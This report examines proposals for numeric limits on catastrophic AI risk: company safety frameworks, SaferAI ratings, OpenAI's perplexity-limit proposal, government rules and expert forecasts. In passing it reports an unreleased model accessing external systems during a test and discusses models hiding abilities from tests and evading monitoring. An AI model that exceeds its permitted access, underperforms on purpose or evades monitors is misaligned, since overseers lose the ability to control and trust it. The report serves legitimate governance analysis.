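Another participant called the proposal "wild", because a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths. A third replied that any choice between risks of extinction involves numbers that large. The reply is fair if a new model reduces other risks, but a model that only makes office work faster would need a different justification. Jones's method values a 1 in 10,000 chance of death at $1,000 for an American, so each new generation of models would have to be worth at least that much to the average person.

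Like Russell's limit, the proposal does not specify whether it applies to each company's models separately or to all companies' models combined. If five companies released similar models, the fifth might add as much risk as the first but much less benefit, because people could already use the other four. A limit based on benefits would therefore have to be stricter for the fifth company than for the first.

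## How developers and regulators have responded

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have adopted any of these limits, and no government appears to have published one. Companies promise to keep risk acceptable, or to take only risks that the benefits justify, but they don't specify a probability of harm in either case. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Such limits would restrict what models can do without setting a maximum probability of harm.

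### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not state those levels. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

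A fixed limit on risk can lead to a different decision than weighing risk against benefits. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would prevent the company from releasing it, however useful it was. Anthropic's current standard would allow the release if the benefits seemed large enough, and would allow a larger risk for a more useful model. Jones's calculations show that this reasoning can justify large risks when the assumed benefits are great.

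Anthropic also recommends standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Readers could disagree about whether a rise in the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.1% is significant.

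Anthropic uses numbers more readily for AI abilities than for harm. One of its thresholds is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI systems seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Its 2023 policy defined a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, but the current one refers to harms such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge their arguments.

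In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The company wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The second framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

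OpenAI therefore has estimates that it could compare with a risk limit, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability. It sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk and judges whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has treated the threshold as crossed. This approach is cautious about what a model can do, but it does not estimate how many novices would try to make a weapon or how often they would succeed.

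In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed general release only after a corporate body found the safety case "adequate". In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote this rule and say they found no statement of how much risk could remain. Google DeepMind revised the framework that September, but SaferAI's review of the industry in December still found no company with a well-defined risk tolerance.

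### The industry's case for capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the forum accepts that risk limits have the most direct link to the effects on society, but objects that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

The forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators could base their limits on accident data and well-understood failures. AI has no such record, may fail in new ways, and interacts with people and institutions that are hard to model. A company can more easily test whether a model gives clear instructions for making a pathogen than estimate how many people will die as a result. The forum therefore calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. They are easier to measure than risk, and they track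 danger more closely than a limit on computing power, which can miss a small but dangerous model. The forum acknowledges that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will use a system.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes more difficulties. People use the same AI model for thousands of purposes, unlike a reactor, which has one, and knowledge that helps develop a drug can also help develop a weapon. Developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. They also worry mainly about people who cause harm on purpose, whereas aviation limits mostly concern unintended failures.

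These are good reasons not to base decisions on a risk estimate alone, as Koessler and colleagues also concluded, but weaker reasons for publishing no limit at all. Aviation best supports the forum's argument, because its regulators had plenty of data before they chose a number. But American nuclear staff proposed their first limit before anyone had calculated the risk of a power reactor.

The companies already use a second kind of threshold to which a risk limit could apply. The forum describes a two-step process in which a company first checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to continue. At the second step, Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms" and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". This requires the company to judge how much risk is left, even if it describes the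 judgment in other terms.

The forum also argues that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, through public debate and suitable institutions. SaferAI agrees that companies should not have the final say, as do Koessler and colleagues. But a company that releases a model before anyone else has decided is making the choice itself, and a provisional number would give the public something specific to debate. The forum expects risk limits to become more useful if estimates improve. That position is at least more open than the one Russell attributes to companies, which is that governments may not impose a requirement nobody knows how to meet.

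### SaferAI's ratings

In its December 2025 review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. To score well, a company had to define the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The researchers found that companies often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions for applying them.

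The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance. A company could therefore improve its audit process by copying a rival's, but it would have had no good model in the industry for setting a numeric risk limit.

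SaferAI graded companies against its own framework, so a company that rejected numeric limits for the Frontier Model Forum's reasons was bound to lose marks. The low scores are therefore not independent evidence that such limits are needed. They do show that companies had not given a precise alternative in words either, since the researchers also looked for measurable qualitative conditions. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. The ratings also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's newer framework.

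### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks and argue that the companies treat their lists of identified dangers as complete. They wrote the criticism for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the views are their own.

Collman and colleagues use the analogy of crossing a minefield. The frameworks describe how to avoid mines that a company can detect, and some describe research into better detectors, but they make almost no allowance for mines that nobody can yet detect. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, notice it in testing, or control it, and then to state the remaining risk.

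Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", where Collman and colleagues would insert "we believe". Tests can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test does not prove that the model lacks it, because a user may later find a better way to draw it out or the model may be hiding it. They also object to Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive models out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood that ability well enough. A company could reasonably leave out a danger if it had shown that the risk was below some stated percentage, but poor understanding is a reason to think the risk might be large.

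Collman and colleagues propose that companies publish a number even if it is a guess, and revise it later. Companies might object that an estimate of unknown dangers would look more scientific than it is. Collman and colleagues answer that a poorly understood risk should have a wide range of uncertainty, and that publishing a guess lets outsiders criticise it. They suspect that companies avoid publishing an estimate because an honest total would alarm investors and legislators. They offer little direct evidence for this, and the technical difficulties that the Frontier Model Forum describes would also explain why companies don't publish one.

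Some of the criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks is out of date because it is based on OpenAI's 2023 version and Anthropic's March 2025 version. OpenAI now treats its tests of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and Anthropic has promised an overall risk assessment in each risk report, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic also admits that it cannot guarantee the safety of its most advanced future models. Neither company has answered the central complaint that readers cannot tell how much remaining risk would make the company stop.

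### Judging a model against its competitors

A company that states no limit on total risk can instead assess how much its own model adds to the risk from everyone else's models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies allowed some comparison of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Under one of the most explicit clauses, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with similar dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind removed a broader clause in September 2025 but may still lower its security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available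 models with weaker security. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

The reasoning is sound if attackers always choose the least protected model. Suppose 100 groups a year try to misuse AI, and company A's safeguards stop half of them. If every group uses A's model, 50 succeed regardless of how company B protects its own model.

The result is different if some groups use B's model out of habit or because they do not know which model has weaker safeguards. Suppose 60 groups use A's model, whose safeguards stop half of them, and 40 use B's, whose safeguards stop 95%. Then 30 groups succeed with A's model and 2 with B's, for a total of 32. If B relaxes its safeguards to stop only 55%, they are still stronger than A's, but 18 groups succeed with B's model and the total rises by half, to 48.

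Williams and colleagues add that company B may misjudge company A, because B cannot easily test a competitor's model for dangerous abilities and A may keep some of its safeguards secret. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If one company's chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that lowers its standards to the same level exposes more people to such advice.

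Small increases in risk can also add up if each new decision starts from the level the last one left, as happens under any marginal limit whose baseline includes earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns of this "risk creep". Risk can accumulate quickly if one careless release gives several companies a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time.

European transport regulation uses comparisons in the opposite way. Under a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway could not cite a rival's more frequent crashes to justify weaker brakes. Williams and colleagues found a closer parallel in biological research, where a laboratory adds relatively little risk by working with a virus that many others already hold. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision.

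Anthropic has since made the comparison with competitors a central part of its policy. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. For models able to automate AI research, it promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions.

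This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when a limit would matter most. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, but does not promise to. If it goes ahead because others are already creating a high risk, it must publish its reasoning, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also promises to admit publicly when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, but the policy sets no level of risk at which it must stop.

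### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. Companies would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

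Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure such limits about a week earlier. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the developer rewards success. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, with lower values being better. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2 and, using natural logarithms, a loss of about 0.69.

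*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as predicting "further transformative capabilities" when the loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.7, which includes the value of 0.69. He did not know what those capabilities would be. He proposed that companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not present the range of 0.68 to 0.7 as that limit. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

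Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why pretraining loss is not a sufficient basis for a limit.

One objection to a limit on loss is that it does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's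 graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they are almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily evade the limit by changing how they train a model so that it scores worse at predicting text but is no less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary English badly, because ordinary English contains that letter, and so would appear weaker than it is.

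Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants progress in monitoring and AI's role in developing new models to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

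Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit might allow. Among open-weight models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, and their best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year, models held at the limit would still gain about 5. Ivanov is not sure the ratio would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

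Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second seems to have passed Pachocki's range. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

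Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress that loss does not capture. Larsen and colleagues consider a temporary limit on perplexity better than none, though worse than other ways to slow AI development. They also think such a limit has an advantage over a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a concrete measurement.

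A limit on loss has the same advantage over a limit on risk, because engineers can measure a model's loss but nobody can measure its chance of causing a catastrophe. Its disadvantage is that, like the 60% test score that Raman and colleagues proposed, it does not specify any harm, probability or period of time, and the danger from a model that meets it would still depend on how people use the model. Even the link between loss and ability is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

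In SaferAI's terms, perplexity would be a key risk indicator, and the monitoring milestone would depend on a key control indicator. Like capability thresholds, the proposal pairs a sign of danger with a required safeguard. To know whether the safeguard is good enough for a model at that level, the companies would still need a risk model and a decision about how much risk to accept.

### What governments ask for

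Governments have mostly asked companies to define unacceptable risk for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most chose abilities. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

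The British government hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, but as of December 2026 neither it nor the Chinese authorities appear to have set a probability limit for frontier AI. Britain's National Risk Register defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This definition covers severity but sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

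The European Union asks companies to document more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice completed in July 2025. A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of model capability for each such risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

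The code therefore requires companies to choose criteria for acceptable risk, a version of the step that Campos found missing from Anthropic's first policy. Companies must estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate in words. The code does not set a probability, number of deaths or amount of expected harm as the limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of the rules the company follows under the code, describes tiers and "acceptable levels" at length without setting a numeric limit on risk.

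The code is also unclear about comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues think it probably allows a company to weaken its protection against theft if an equally capable model is already public. They could not tell whether a company may relax its safeguards against misuse for the same reason.

In the United States, California has the most specific definition of catastrophic harm. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a probability above which such a risk is unacceptable. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

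This may discourage companies from adopting a numeric limit. A company that promised to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 would give the state a specific claim to investigate, whereas a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break. SaferAI's reviewers noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Company policies have also shaped the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Regulators therefore started from documents that already relied on capability thresholds. OpenAI has called on Congress to continue in this direction with mandatory "capability-based" national regulation.

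The federal government has a secret threshold for deciding which models to examine. An executive order of June 2026 provides for benchmark tests to identify a "covered frontier model", leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, and allows the government to classify the testing process. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the thresholds and the list of covered models remained secret, and that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing on the rules. Smaller companies worry that the largest ones are shaping those rules. Because the order bases the decision on benchmark tests, the threshold probably concerns a model's abilities, as the companies' own thresholds do, rather than the chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

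## The proposed limits compared with each other and with risk estimates

Russell is the only prominent researcher in this debate to propose a numeric limit on the chance of human extinction from AI. Most of the other figures are meant to illustrate a method. A 2026 expert panel's estimates imply a yearly risk 70,000 to 80,000 times the upper end of his range, although the panel was judging a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, not extinction. No test of an AI system could confirm a risk as low as Russell wants.

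### The figures in one table

The table shows expected deaths, calculated by multiplying each probability by the number of people who would die. Extinction today would mean 8.2 billion deaths. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he counts a 0.1% cut in the chance of extinction as more than eight million expected lives saved. A blank cell means that the proposal gives no figure, or too little information to calculate one.

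| Who | Status | Harm | Probability | Expected deaths | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Rough limit | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 8.2 billion ÷ 100 million = 82 a year; 8.2 billion ÷ 1 billion = 8.2 a year | Comparison with reactors and asteroids |
| Arthur Compton, according to Pearl Buck | Disputed limit for the atomic bomb | Destruction of the earth | 3 in a million, once | 2.3 billion × 3 in a million ≈ 6,900 | Magazine interview, 1959 |
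| Max Tegmark | Request for a calculation, no limit | Loss of control of superintelligence | | | |
| Siméon Campos | Illustration | Death of more than 1% of humanity | 0.1% or 1%, no period | At least 82 million × 0.1% = 82,000, or × 1% = 820,000 | Invented example |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Tentative range, before safeguards | 1,000 deaths or more | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year | At least 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a year; 1,000 ÷ 10 billion = 0.0000001 a year | Limits in other industries |
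| Centre for the Governance of AI | Illustration | Someone acquires a biological weapon | A rise of 0.01% | | Invented example |
| SaferAI | Illustration | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% a year | | Invented example |
| SaferAI | Illustration | $500 million in damage | 1% a year | | Invented example |
| Oxford memo on risk tiers | Illustration | A "serious harm", undefined | 1% acceptable, 5% unacceptable, no period | | Invented example |
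| Future of Life Institute | Firm requirement, value left to governments | "Major harm", undefined | | | |
| Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment | Scale of risk levels, no limit | From 1 death upwards | | | |
| Raman and colleagues, Berkeley | Limit of 60% on a test score | | | | Slightly above the 50% that guessing would give |
| Charles Jones | Illustration | Human extinction | 1.9% to 95%, once | 8.2 billion × 1.9% ≈ 156 million; × 95% ≈ 7.8 billion | Value of AI's benefits |
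| Nick Bostrom | Illustration | Death of everyone now alive | 97%, once | 8.2 billion × 97% ≈ 8 billion | Gain in life expectancy |
| Participant in an online discussion | Informal limit | Human extinction | 1 in 10,000 per model generation | 8.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 820,000 per generation | Judgement about other risks AI might reduce |

Compton's number is even less certain than it appears in the table. Tegmark's paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives it as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure Buck reported. The Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as one in three million. The paper's figure is 90 times the Guardian's, so the expected deaths range from about 770 to 69,000.

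Converting the risk of a single action into a yearly risk requires knowing how often people will take that action. If AI companies together released two model generations a year, each at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000, or 20,000 times the upper end of Russell's range. Tegmark and his co-authors make a similar point about the Compton constant. If each attempt to supervise a superintelligence carries some risk, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

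### Why the numbers are so far apart

Judged by probability alone, Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the loose end of the IAPS range. Judged by expected deaths, it is far looser, at 82 a year against 0.1. IAPS was thinking of disasters that kill about 1,000 people. Extended to extinction in proportion to the number of deaths, its loosest figure becomes:

1 in 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 82 billion per year.

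This is 820 times stricter than one in 100 million. Simple proportion may be the wrong way to adjust for severity, but any comparison of the two figures has to adjust for it somehow.

The proposed limits also apply to different things. IAPS wants a threshold for each model, while SaferAI expects each developer to have its own limit. Jones treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single choice for all of society, and Russell does not specify what his limit applies to. SaferAI's illustration would allow each developer a 10% yearly chance of enabling damage to critical infrastructure. If ten developers each had that chance and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be 65% a year.

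For misuse, the choice between limiting total risk and limiting marginal risk can determine whether anyone can comply. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths of 0.3% (300 expected deaths) without certain AI abilities and 1.5% (1,500 expected deaths) with them. The 0.3% baseline is already 30 times a total-risk limit of 1 in 10,000, so no developer could meet that limit by improving its own model. A marginal-risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply only to the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds, which are 120 times the limit.

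The proposed limits differ most depending on whether they count AI's benefits. Jones's lowest cut-off, 1.9%, is 38,000 times the total risk that Russell's limit would allow over 50 years, and better data on AI would not close that gap.

### What the expert panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of specialists about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about catastrophic risk.

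The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a global AI-related catastrophe if, over a span of five years, it leaves dead more than 10% of those who were living when the span began. AI must also be the direct cause. With today's population, that means more than 820 million deaths. Read literally, the 10% could include people who would have died anyway, who make up nearly 4% of the population in any five years, but the forecasters presumably had only deaths from the catastrophe in mind.

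The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A probability *P* over several years converts to a constant yearly probability as follows:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1 ÷ number of years).

The 0.3% estimate covers about 4.5 years, from June 2026 to the end of 2030, so it averages 6.7 in 10,000 a year. The 2050 estimate averages 8.2 in 10,000 a year over 24.5 years, and the 2100 estimate averages 6.9 in 10,000. The near-constant rate is a little surprising, since the danger presumably depends on abilities that AI systems have yet to gain. The same experts thought the risk depended heavily on the speed of progress. Their median estimate for 2030 falls to 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and rises to 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

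The experts' estimate of a yearly risk of 7 to 8 in 10,000 is 70,000 to 80,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. But Russell's limit is for extinction, while the estimate includes catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest alive. The estimate is compatible with his limit only if no more than about one in 70,000 of these catastrophes would end in extinction. If the limit instead rose in proportion as deaths fell, it would allow an event with 820 million deaths once in 10 million years, and the experts' estimate would be 7,000 to 8,000 times that limit.

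The estimate also implies a high individual risk. If each such catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a person's yearly chance of dying in one would be about 1 in 13,000. If each killed 15%, that chance would exceed 1 in 10,000, the level the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable for a member of the public near a plant.

The experts were much less optimistic about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's estimate was 35%. The experts' figure works out at about 4% a year, some 200 times the frequency that Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls intolerable for an accident with 50 deaths. However, the British criterion applies to one industrial site, while the forecast covers all AI and includes purely financial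 disasters.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute also began publishing weekly forecasts by AI models. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The published figure is the median of the forecasts from four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

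The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports AI models' forecasts, made on 10 September, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The forecasts were 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The models' median for the next 12 months was 0.01%, the lowest yearly risk in any of these estimates and still 10,000 times Russell's limit.

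The institute takes these forecasts seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. However, a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, and nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind. All four models also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products the forecasts concern, and models with similar training may make the same errors. The economist and journalist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees more promise in the institute's forecasts of smaller losses. People can check those forecasts against events and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

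### The higher figures from inside the laboratories

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger's figure averages more than 1% a year, which is at least a million times Russell's limit. It is also more than twelve times the panel's yearly estimate, even though the panel was estimating the chance of a less severe event.

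| Estimate | Event | Probability | Probability per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Expert panel | More than 10% of people die | 0.3% by 2030 | 6.7 in 10,000 | 67,000 |
| Expert panel | More than 10% of people die | 2% by 2050 | 8.2 in 10,000 | 82,000 |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die | 1% by 2030 | 22 in 10,000 | 220,000 |
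| AI models | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% by 2030 | 11 in 10,000 | 110,000 |
| AI models | At least 10% of people die | 6% by 2050 | 25 in 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Evan Hubinger | Everyone dies | Over 10% in a decade | Over 105 in 10,000 | Over 1 million |

Other well-known risk estimates are too vague to include. The most quoted is Dario Amodei's 25%. Axios reports it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", with no date, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Human survival under a dictatorship might fit the first description but not the second. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

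Laboratory staff see unreleased models before outsiders do, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. But people who work on AI safety are more likely than most to have chosen the job because they were already worried. It is hard to tell how much of the gap each factor explains. Rapid progress alone does not explain the gap, since the panel's median for 2050 is only 5% even if progress is rapid.

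Surveys of outside experts can also produce high risk estimates if they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 are each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophic outcome here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). With pragmatic safety measures, the number of risks above 10% falls to five.

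If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 85% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied only about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event with just 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The risks surely overlap, and the MIT question assumes that nobody acts. Many small frauds might also add up to $100 billion in losses without any single disaster. Even so, the two groups' estimates are hard to reconcile. A regulator should probably not rely on one survey to decide how far present risks exceed a limit.

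### How low a risk testing can show

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To get this result, suppose the true failure rate is *p* and ask how high it could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate that many hours. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

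AI developers can run millions of tests at once, so they can bound the rate of small failures much better than an aircraft maker could with test flights. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer in ten million simulated conversations. The true rate could still be 3 in 10 million, and if people held a billion conversations a day, the model could give 300 dangerous answers daily. To estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from that rate, the developer would have to know what people do with those answers. Each trial of that whole process would be a year in the real world, so developers can't run enough trials to measure the yearly chance directly.

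Testing can help more with the looser limits. In SaferAI's infrastructure example, each attempted attack may have at most a 0.026% chance of success. Confirming this would take about 11,000 realistic attempts, all unsuccessful. If each attempt took an expert one day, 45 experts would need a year. Automated attackers could do it much faster, but the result would then apply only to attackers no better than the automated ones.

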